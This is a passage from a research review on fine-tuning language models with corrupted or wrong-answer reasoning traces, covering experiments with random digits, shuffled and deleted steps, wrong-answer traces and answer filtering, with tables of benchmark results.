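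Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) ran the most direct test in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in which numbers wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. In some training chains, they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the right answer. They separately varied how often one of the numbers in the problem was wrong. After training, they changed the intermediate number in the model's own output and checked whether the answer changed with it.

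When the intermediate step had little noise in training, the model's answer followed that step. Above a threshold of noise, the model calculated the answer from the problem, so the step hardly affected it. When 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps were noisy, a single model showed both behaviors at different stages of training. Between those stages, it compared the step with the problem, predicting the answer confidently if they agreed and spreading its probability almost evenly over all the numbers if they didn't.

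The intermediate stage partly supports the idea that a model checks one source against another, but the model ended up ignoring the noisy step. Havrilla and Iyer's clean problems and heavily corrupted traces should favour the same strategy. The comparison is imperfect because Wang, Alazali and Zhong always kept the answer correct, whereas Havrilla and Iyer seem to have applied digit noise to the answer as well. At 70% noise, a ten-digit answer would be entirely right in only about one trace in 20,000. Their model must have learned the digits of the answer separately, since its training data almost never contained a complete correct answer.

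A model can bypass a bad step only if it can compute that step's result another way. When Wang, Alazali and Zhong made the first step harder by adding another operation to the problem, their models kept following the written step at higher noise rates.

### Hidden work and missing lines

The harder tasks in Havrilla and Iyer's study were more sensitive to local errors. Median finding was largely unaffected when 25% of the digits were corrupted, but at higher corruption rates accuracy fell to about 50% as the share of noisy traces approached 100%. Most failures came from even-length lists, where the model has to average the two middle numbers. It could usually still sort a list and copy its middle number. Even so, this model did better than the one trained on clean answers alone, which reached 30.6%.

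In mixed arithmetic, the model mostly made errors in the additions and subtractions inside multiplication and division, where the trace gave only the result. These calculations can involve several digits at once. The model sees the pair 7 and 8 hundreds of times, but it may see a particular pair of long numbers only once, so it cannot learn the right result from the majority of examples and has to infer a rule from many different noisy ones. Writing out the steps would break each long calculation into digit pairs that the model sees often.

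Parity problems are an extreme case. The task is to multiply k of the input bits, each 1 or −1, without being told which ones. Learning this from inputs and answers alone is very hard when the bits are random, but a trace can break it into products of two bits. In *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025) analysed a simplified transformer that learns from such traces and proved that it tolerates flipped intermediate bits only if the share of affected samples is on the order of 1/k. A majority of correct bits is therefore not always enough. When adding numbers, the model can recover a corrupted digit from the two digits above it, but in parity it does not know in advance which bits to consult.

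Deleting lines had a different effect from changing digits. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted 75% of the lines in every trace, addition accuracy fell to about 60%, but it was 91% when they deleted all the intermediate lines, because the model learned to give the answer directly. That is below the earlier 97.2%, perhaps because the model trained for fewer passes. Elsewhere, the paper gives the most harmful deletion rate as 50% or 70%, but by each account partial traces were worse than none.

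Havrilla and Iyer attribute this to the variety of forms. When most lines are missing, but different ones each time, the model never sees a consistent layout. Variety cannot be the only cause, because models tolerated low deletion rates, even though it is as hard to guess whether a particular line is present when 25% are deleted as when 75% are. The size of the gaps probably matters too. The next surviving line is on average 1.3 lines further on at a deletion rate of 25%, but four lines further on at 75%. At the higher rate, the model has to learn jumps of varying size, each combining several operations.

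### Errors that carry over

With propagating errors in every trace, accuracy collapsed on all tasks once the noise rate exceeded 50%. Median finding failed above 30%, when the model could no longer learn how or when to divide by two.

Havrilla and Iyer attribute the greater harm from propagating errors to the lack of correct steps to consult, but the later steps are still correct calculations from a wrong number. A trace that continues "7 + 8 = 13" with "write 3, carry 1" still shows correctly how to write and carry digits. Local errors break the link between neighbouring lines, so a model that learned only how each line follows from the one before should cope better with propagating errors. That it copes worse suggests that it also relates each line to the problem, since the trace and the problem disagree from a propagating error until the end.

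Another, less interesting explanation is that a 50% noise rate corrupts more of a trace when errors propagate than when they are local. Suppose a calculation produces 20 numbers, each from the one before, and each has a 10% chance of being changed at random. The last number is wrong in about 10% of traces if errors are local, but in up to 88% if they propagate. The damage could also be greater than the noise rate suggests if errors occur inside hidden sub-routines, because several changes may occur between one visible line and the next.

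Propagating errors also changed the length of the traces, sometimes making them much longer. Havrilla's earlier abstract, *Training LLMs with Noisy Algorithmic Chain of Thought*, describes local noise as changing the content of a trace but not its form, and propagating noise as changing both. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the harm comes from wrong numbers and how much from a less regular form. A cleaner experiment would let errors propagate while keeping the number and order of the lines fixed.

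*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the form fixed but used a harsher kind of error. The model had to add 31 numbers, with sums that wrap around after 6, and write the running total after each. At every step, the teacher that produced the traces had a 20% chance of drawing a random digit. After the first wrong total, all later totals were random too. The model learned nothing from training on the finished traces, even after more than a million examples. A model of this kind reached perfect accuracy after about 160,000 clean traces.

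Since a random digit is sometimes right by chance, the actual error rate was about 17% per step. At that rate, only 0.3% of the traces would reach the final total without an error. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of traces needed grows exponentially with trace length, by a factor of 1/(1 − η) per step for a noise rate η. With 31 steps and 20% noise, about 1,000 times as many traces are needed. The proof does not apply directly to Havrilla and Iyer's experiment, because the steps after an error still followed from the wrong number and so were usable examples of the procedure.

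The same noisy teacher became useful when, as in DAgger, the student wrote the trace and the teacher only suggested what should come next, so the teacher's errors did not enter the text that followed. Students trained with the method of Sriraman and colleagues, in which the student always writes its most probable token, reached perfect accuracy. Standard versions of the method, in which the student samples its tokens at random, failed because the student's random errors spoiled the rest of the trace.

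Errors can accumulate quickly even when each one is rare. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes this point about parity traces, in which a flipped bit affects all later ones. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of flipping the running result, the final bit is wrong 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing training documents with many propagating errors and worrying less about moderate local noise. Their results support this for procedures written out in small steps, but they tested only one model size and only random errors, not systematic ones.

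### Noisy algorithmic prompts

Havrilla and Iyer also put their traces into prompts for GPT-4. With six clean examples, it solved 92% of the addition problems, 37% of the median problems and 27% of the multiplication problems. GPT-3.5-turbo solved none, so the researchers tested noise only on GPT-4. Each score is based on 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

GPT-4's addition accuracy fell steadily to zero as the share of examples with wrong digits rose. Its accuracy at finding the median of five numbers fell to 20%, the same as picking one of them at random. Propagating errors destroyed performance on both tasks even when few examples contained them.

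This seems to conflict with the mild effect of invalid reasoning in prompts about word problems. Havrilla and Iyer attribute the difference to the unusual procedure in their traces, which GPT-4 can learn only from the examples, whereas it already knows how to solve ordinary word problems. The number of examples matters too. Six additions of ten-digit numbers contain 60 columns, fewer than the 100 possible digit pairs, so most pairs appear once or not at all, and GPT-4 has no majority of correct examples from which to recover the right digit.

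The results with deleted lines complicate this explanation. As the share of examples with missing lines rose, GPT-4's accuracy first fell and then recovered, and it added well when almost all the lines were gone. GPT-4 could therefore add long numbers without the procedure in the examples, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason it failed with random digits. It was probably continuing the corrupted pattern when it would have done better to ignore it.

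## Long reasoning traces with random digits and shuffled steps

The traces in Havrilla and Iyer's study came from a program that followed a fixed procedure. Reasoning models write much longer traces, often thousands of tokens, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted traces of this kind before fine-tuning a model on them. The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", refers to the finding that wrong digits harmed the model's performance much less than steps in the wrong order.

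### Seven sets of traces

The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open model that reasons at length before answering. Li and colleagues selected 4,618 of its traces on mathematics problems, all with the right final answer, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a student model that normally writes short solutions. Each trace has a long section of thoughts followed by a solution block that explains the final solution step by step.

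The researchers damaged the content by replacing digits with random ones from 0 to 9 or removing words that signal reflection, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They also trained on an equal number of traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer. To damage the structure, they had another model split the thoughts into steps, with a new step at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other traces, leaving the solution block intact.

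The invented examples below show each kind of damage for the problem of summing the odd numbers from 1 to 19.

| Kind of trace | Thoughts |
|---|---|
| Clean | There are 10 odd numbers, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. Wait, their average is 10, so it is 10 × 10 = 100. Let me check: the first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 10 = 100. |
| Wrong answer | There are 9 odd numbers. Let me check their average: (1 + 19) / 2 = 10. So the sum is 9 × 10 = 90. |
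| Random digits | There are 40 odd numbers, so the sum is 17 × 9 = 92. Wait, their average is 80, so it is 13 × 10 = 600. Let me check: the first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 74 = 150. |
| Reflection words removed | There are 10 odd numbers, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. Their average is 10, so it is 10 × 10 = 100. The first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 10 = 100. |
| Steps shuffled | Wait, their average is 10, so it is 10 × 10 = 100. Let me check: the first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 10 = 100. There are 10 odd numbers, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. |
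| Steps deleted | There are 10 odd numbers, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. Let me check: the first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 10 = 100. |
| Foreign steps | There are 10 odd numbers, so the sum is 10 × 9 = 90. Alternatively, angle B is 40°, so the triangle is isosceles. Let me check: the first n odd numbers sum to n × n, and 10 × 10 = 100. |

Li and colleagues tested each model on four sets of competition problems: MATH500, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the number of AIME problems solved.

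| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 | 5 |
| Clean | 66.3 | 12 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 9 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 | 0 |
| All reflection words removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
| A third of steps deleted | 62.3 | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 4 |
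| A third of steps foreign | 63.7 | 10 |
| All steps foreign | 44.5 | 3 |

The reported average for the untrained student appears to be a mistake. The student's four scores, 84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6, average 54.2, and Li and colleagues give 54.2 elsewhere in the paper. Clean traces therefore raised the average by about 12 points rather than 10. Wrong-answer traces produced 73% of that gain, and traces with 70% random digits produced 64%. With all steps shuffled, the student scored about 2 points above its starting level, not slightly below it.

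### How much of this is noise?

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points on the four-test average. The model trained on wrong answers averaged 3.2 points below the one trained on clean traces, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points. Li and colleagues trained each model only once, as they state in the later conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*.

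The scores in the paper vary too much to show whether moderate damage to content does a little harm or none. Removing 20% of the reflection words led to a lower average (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9). A model trained on 17,000 clean traces from the same teacher, including some on programming, averaged 62.0 on the same four tests, as did the model trained on 70% random digits.

The largest drops are much harder to attribute to chance. Replacing all steps with foreign ones lowered accuracy by 22 points on average, and accuracy also fell on the larger tests, including from 58.5% to 41.1% on OlympiadBench.

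### From 70% to 100% random digits

Accuracy collapses at 100% because training then pushes the model towards writing random digits. At 70%, the right digit is still the most common one, as in Havrilla and Iyer's additions. The researchers seem to have randomised the digits of the final answers too, since accuracy on MATH500 would probably not have dropped from 84.8% to 5.4% if the solution blocks had stayed intact. The score of 2.7% therefore mainly reflects that the model could no longer write numbers correctly, and it might still have chosen the right method.

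The collapse also implies that training lasted long enough for the model to learn to reproduce the noise. A model that had fully learned 70% noise, and sampled digits according to their probabilities, would get a three-digit answer right only about 5% of the time. The actual model solved nine of the 30 AIME problems, whose answers have up to three digits, so it probably wrote the most likely digit or sampled in a way that strongly favoured it.

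### Reflection words without better reasoning

The model trained on fully shuffled traces used 210 reflection words per AIME response, compared with 143 for the model trained on clean traces. Its responses were also longer, at about 18,000 tokens compared with 13,000, but it solved only seven problems, while the clean-trace model solved twelve. More than 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

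Accurate copying would produce this result. The traces had been split into steps at points of reflection, so most steps after the first open with such a phrase. If a typical trace had about 13 steps, shuffling would put a later step first 92% of the time. The model trained on foreign steps made similar mistakes, such as introducing a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Removing the reflection words did little harm, but reflection itself may still be necessary. In the invented example, the second sentence still corrects the first without the word "wait". In *OpenThoughts*, a project to build open training data for reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used phrases such as "wait" to find the self-reflection in 12,000 traces and cut it out. This reduced the average length from 11,600 tokens to about 330, and the trained model's average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 26.3%.

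Some of that drop comes from the traces being shorter. When Guha and colleagues instead kept complete traces of up to 2,048 tokens, including the self-reflection, accuracy was 34.2%. The model in that experiment also trained on fewer traces, so the experiments do not separate the effect of reflection from that of length or the amount of data.

### Is it structure or content?

The slogan depends on comparing very different amounts of damage. When a third of the steps were shuffled, deleted or foreign, the averages were 62.3, 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as for wrong answers or missing reflection words. When the damage was complete, random digits did far more harm than any change to the steps, but only the step experiments kept the correct solution block.

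The structural changes also damage content. A step about the angles of a triangle is irrelevant to a sum of odd numbers, while a trace with random digits still names the right method and keeps its variables and operations. Shuffling keeps every sentence but breaks the links between them, so in the example the correction comes before the mistake. A model that learns to write in this order has to state results before working them out. To test order alone, researchers would have to shuffle only steps that do not depend on each other, such as two separate checks of the same result.

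Shuffled text can still contain usable information. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reasoning models can extract answers from traces with missing and reordered steps given to them as input. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, the model had to generate the trace itself, so it could not rely on results from an earlier, orderly calculation.

Whether the model can predict the damage may explain these results better than the distinction between structure and content. A random digit is different each time, so the model can learn little from it except to be less certain. Shuffled traces usually start in the middle and foreign steps are always irrelevant, and the model copied these regular patterns. This explanation would also fit the prompting experiments by Wang, Min and colleagues, where irrelevant solutions misled a model more than invalid ones did.

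Deleting steps also shortens the trace, which is a separate problem. With all the thoughts deleted, the student model learned only from the solution blocks and wrote about 600 tokens per AIME problem. Li and colleagues also trained the student on short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection. Its scores on the four tests averaged 43.8, slightly below the result for foreign steps, even though the steps in these solutions were in their original order. Before this training, the student may already have written better short solutions than the ones it learned to imitate. A score below the untrained student's therefore does not by itself show that disordered steps caused the harm.

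The effect of deleting steps also depends on the teacher model. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), researchers deleted a random 20% of the steps from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and trained Qwen3-8B on the rest. Its score on BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, was 5% higher than with the full traces. The same kind of deletion was much more harmful when the traces came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-R1's traces contain many redundant steps.

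Li and colleagues dropped the slogan from the title of the conference version and now call structure "a key" to learning. They also warn that their findings may not apply to training on much larger datasets. The main chart in this version covers damage up to about 70%, so it omits the collapse at 100% random digits. A later survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), summarises the finding more cautiously, as a contrast between structure and "surface content".

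### What the student already knew

Li and colleagues also found that the student could learn to write long, reflective traces when they trained only a small set of added weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so training adjusts only 640,000 weights, 2.6% as many. In the experiments, LoRA trained fewer than 5% of the model's parameters.

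With 7,000 clean traces from QwQ, LoRA averaged 63.6% on the four mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while training all the weights averaged 62.7%. With 17,000 traces, LoRA averaged 64.4% and full training 61.1%, but most of that difference came from eight problems on AMC 2023. With 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, full training did slightly better than LoRA and solved 17 AIME problems, compared with 15 for LoRA.

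Earlier studies had found LoRA weak at teaching new knowledge, so Li and colleagues infer that the student mainly learned a pattern of reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not use LoRA on the damaged traces, and the success of a small update does not show what the update contains.

The student's performance before training is stronger evidence. It already solved 84.8% of MATH500, so it did not need to learn arithmetic from the traces. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuned students did about as well as the same models before fine-tuning when a checker picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts from the latter. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and clean long traces improved it only marginally.

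Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested this more directly by training each model only on problems it had already answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many correct traces for these problems improved the models' scores on other mathematics tests nearly as much as training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Since the models could already find the answers, they must have learned something else, such as a tendency to work through problems at length. The random-digit result, like the earlier prompting results, may therefore not hold for models that cannot yet do the task.

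### Wrong answers and harder problems

The wrong-answer traces in Li and colleagues' experiment may have come from different problems than the correct traces. A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so its failed attempts will usually include more of them. Hard problems may teach a model more, which could hide some of the harm from the errors.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on either 151,251 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that passed their tests or the same number that failed. The model trained on failed solutions scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for the model trained on passing solutions. When the researchers investigated the gap, they found that the failed solutions came from harder problems.

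Yu and colleagues reduced this difference by drawing both sets from the same 3,000 mathematics problems. A Qwen3-4B teacher attempted each problem 16 times, producing 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong traces. Across several Qwen and Llama models, training on the wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on the right ones and preserved 94.7% of the gain over the untrained models. This supports the original finding, but the comparison still isn't fully matched because the wrong set is 16% larger and draws more heavily on hard problems. The traces averaged only 1,337 tokens, so they contained much less backtracking than QwQ's.

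A wrong final answer is also a poor indicator of how many steps are wrong. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 wrong-answer mathematics traces. It assigned 2,599 of them to a category called "Evaluation System" and only 27 to calculation errors. If that label means the answer was marked wrongly or came in an unexpected form, most of these traces may have contained sound reasoning. Such traces may also work well because text written by a related model is closer to what the student would write itself, a possibility that *Shape of Thought* (2025) considers.

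*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) separated the effect of the steps from that of the answer by training models on correct answers paired with traces that a program could verify as right or wrong. Wrong traces did not consistently lower the models' accuracy.

### Filtering traces by their answers

Guha and colleagues tested whether discarding traces with wrong answers helps. For each filter, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied the filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining answers. For mathematics, no filter beat a random selection. Using a GPT model to verify the answers lowered average accuracy from 41.6% to 40.0%.

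They also compared filtered and unfiltered data in other settings. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second row is for LiveCodeBench, and the others are averages over tests in mathematics, programming and science.

| Student and filter | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics answers verified by a GPT model | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| 7B, programs checked with model-written tests | 38.5 | 36.0 |
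| 7B, earlier OpenThoughts-114K dataset | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| 32B, earlier OpenThoughts-114K dataset | 62.1 | 64.5 |

In programming and science, some filters did better than random selection, but training on all the answers worked about as well as those filters. Guha and colleagues therefore left their final dataset of 1.2 million traces unfiltered. The unfiltered set in this comparison had an advantage because it contained twice as many traces. But the filtered set costs just as much to generate, so the comparison is the relevant one for a developer with a fixed budget.

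The results do not show that errors are useful, because filtering also changes the mix of problems. It removes those that the teacher rarely solves and those that the checker cannot handle, such as mathematical proofs, which have no single number to compare with a reference answer. When Guha and colleagues removed proof questions from the earlier dataset, the 7B model's average fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Ahmad and colleagues also got their best result, 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, without a filter, but their unfiltered set had nearly three times as many solutions as the filtered one. The gain for the 32B model in the last row of the table suggests that larger students may benefit more from correct traces, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

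## Traces that end in the wrong answer as fine-tuning data

Developers usually discard traces with wrong final answers, but Li and colleagues found that training a student model on them gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* reports that some small models even learned more from wrong-answer traces than from correct solutions written by people.

### Human solutions and model traces

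The researchers had a larger model, usually Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each training problem. From each problem's solutions, they drew one trace with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They then fine-tuned students on right-answer traces, wrong-answer traces or the human solutions published with the problems. They used problems from MATH, GSM8K and Countdown, which has no human solutions. The task in Countdown is to combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

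The table gives accuracy in percent. For trained students, it is the best score reached during ten passes over the data.

| Student and test | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, four examples | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH500 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 53 | 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
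| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0 | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0 | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on wrong-answer traces instead of human solutions gave a small but repeatable gain on MATH500. Over five runs with different random seeds, the student averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces. Wrong-answer traces also beat human solutions by 2 or 3 points under all six combinations of batch size and learning rate tested.

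But human solutions were a weak baseline. In three of the four Gemma and Llama results on MATH500 and GSM8K, training on them gave the same score as putting four examples in the model's prompt without fine-tuning it. Human solutions worked best for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH500.

The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test itself, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Llama-3.1-8B's best checkpoint scored 23% on MATH500 with wrong-answer traces and 19% with human solutions, but the averages over all checkpoints reversed that order, at 15% and 17%. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages and the maxima give the same order.

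The GSM8K sets contain only 594 traces each, because the teacher rarely failed. Wrong-answer traces beat right-answer traces there by two points for Gemma-2-2B and by one for Llama-3.1-8B, but did one point worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences this small could be due to chance on a test of 1,319 problems. The jump from 4% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B is far too large to be chance. However, the student more likely learned to use an existing skill and to present its answer in the expected form than learned new arithmetic, because ten passes over 594 traces, at 256 traces per update, amount to only about 25 updates, and the learning rate was low.

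The right and wrong traces also came from partly different problems. For MATH, the teacher produced right-answer traces for 5,809 of the 7,500 problems and wrong-answer traces for 6,076. If each trace belongs to a different problem, the wrong-answer set includes about 1,700 problems that the teacher never solved and leaves out about 1,400 that it never got wrong. The harder problems in the wrong-answer set may have offset some of the harm from its errors, as may also have happened in the programming data of Ahmad and colleagues.

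### Failed searches in Countdown

On Countdown, all three students were about twice as accurate after fine-tuning on right-answer traces as after fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces. One problem is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. A right-answer trace calculates 86 − 50 = 36, then 63 + 36 = 99, then 99 − 42 = 57. A wrong-answer trace starts with a correct step, 86 − 42 = 44, but ends with an expression that equals 31.

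A word-problem trace that slips only in the last line still shows a usable method. In Countdown, the method is to choose operations that lead to the target, and a failed trace never shows a successful choice. It can still demonstrate the rules, because the researchers kept only wrong-answer traces whose final expression obeyed them. Learning the rules and the answer format could explain much of Gemma-2-2B's rise from 6% with four examples to 16% after training.

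### Closeness to the student's own text

The researchers offer two explanations for why wrong-answer traces help. The first is that text from a related model resembles the student's own writing, so learning from it requires smaller weight changes. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on right-answer traces and 0.58 on wrong-answer traces. If these are averages per token, the student assigned a probability of about 42% to a typical token in a human solution, compared with 57% for one in a right-answer trace.

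To test this explanation, the researchers had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their logic. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B did better with the paraphrases than with the teacher's own traces with right answers (34%) or wrong answers (32%).

The effect was even larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The model scored 28% after training on human programs and 46% after training on paraphrases of them. Training on programs that failed at least one test gave 45%, and training on programs that passed gave 47%. Style therefore seems to account for nearly all of the gain. However, the teacher wrote only code for these tasks, so this comparison involves no separate reasoning steps.

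Paraphrasing barely changed the measured closeness. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop in loss of 0.03. By comparison, the starting losses for human solutions and right-answer traces differed by 0.29. Yet for Gemma-2-2B, paraphrasing produced half of the 6-point gain from right-answer traces. Something that perplexity doesn't measure must matter, possibly the answer format. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with the line "Final Answer: The final answer is", which the test prompt specifies. The human solution does not end with this line.

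Traces from the student itself are a stronger test, because no text could be closer to its own style, and they show that closeness alone is not enough. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% on MATH500 after training on its own wrong-answer traces, less than with human solutions. Its own right-answer traces gave 19%, compared with 23% for the larger teacher's right-answer traces, though the student's set had only 1,295 traces.

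Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared close and distant teachers using only traces that ended in the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics traces from either the larger Qwen3-14B or a closer teacher, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Mathematics scores were similar, but on twelve tests outside mathematics, the student averaged 38.7 with the closer teacher's traces and 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's. A mixture with 70% of the traces from the closer teacher did best, at 40.1.

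Much of this difference comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's traces scored about 1% on both, although guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It probably did not state its answers in the format the scoring program required. Without these two tests, the averages are 43.2 and 41.7, so the advantage of the closer source shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.5.

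### Sound steps before a wrong answer

The second explanation in *Shape of Thought* is that many steps in a wrong-answer trace are sound. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Three choices include both mathematics courses, three include Algebra but not Geometry, and three include Geometry but not Algebra, so the answer is 9.

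On a problem about choosing courses, a trace from Gemma-2-27B-IT reached the right answer by luck. It counted the choices with both mathematics courses three times and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A wrong-answer trace is a better lesson in counting, because it split the problem into the correct three cases. Its mistake was to use six instead of three as the number of ways to pick two courses out of three, which gave 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

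The researchers checked ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces by hand for each of two teachers:

| Teacher | Right answer, fully correct | Right answer, fundamentally flawed | Wrong answer, minor problems | Wrong answer, fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

These proportions may not be typical of Gemma's traces. Four flawed traces out of ten are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the choice of problems probably raised the number of flawed traces. The comparison needed right and wrong answers to the same questions, so it could only include questions that the teacher sometimes failed, where lucky answers are more likely. If the proportions were typical, sorting the traces by their answers would hardly separate sound reasoning from unsound.

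Yu and colleagues give a similar example from their wrong-answer traces. The problem is to multiply 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The wrong-answer trace uses the cancellation but starts counting one term too late and ends with 503/2.

Both examples contain propagating errors, in which the later steps follow correctly from an early mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) also reports that early errors in wrong-answer traces typically carry through to the end. Havrilla and Iyer found propagating errors especially harmful, but they introduced them at random, often several times per trace. A trace with a single misread number still contains a long stretch of valid reasoning.

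*Shape of Thought* tests how much the sound steps matter by removing them. It prompts Gemma-2-27B-IT to use invented formulas and false reasoning in every step of its solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The trace multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The paper then trains Gemma-2-2B on a mix of such traces and traces with right answers.

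| Training data | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right-answer traces | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19 | 0.58 |
| Human solutions | 17 | 0.86 |

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because accuracy falls by 15 points while the starting loss barely changes. The student trained only on flawed traces, which were written in a familiar style but had false reasoning throughout, scored below the untrained model's 12%. Ordinary wrong-answer traces must therefore contain something useful that the flawed ones lack, most likely sound steps.

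The researchers describe the 25% mixture as evidence of tolerance because it still matched human solutions, but it lost 5 of the 6 points by which right-answer traces had beaten them. Random digits did far less harm at similar rates in Havrilla and Iyer's additions, perhaps because a model can copy the habit of inventing formulas, just as it can copy the habit of starting in the middle of a shuffled trace.

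### Gains outside the subject of training

Tian and colleagues found that training on wrong-answer traces could even give better results than training on right-answer traces, mainly on subjects other than the one in the training data. They collected traces from Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens. They trained each student model for 20 passes on either right-answer or wrong-answer traces, with the same number in each set. For mathematics, each set had about 3,600 traces.

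The table gives average accuracy in percent after training on mathematics. The general tests are MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Student | Mathematics: right-answer traces | Mathematics: wrong-answer traces | General: untrained | General: right-answer traces | General: wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
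| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

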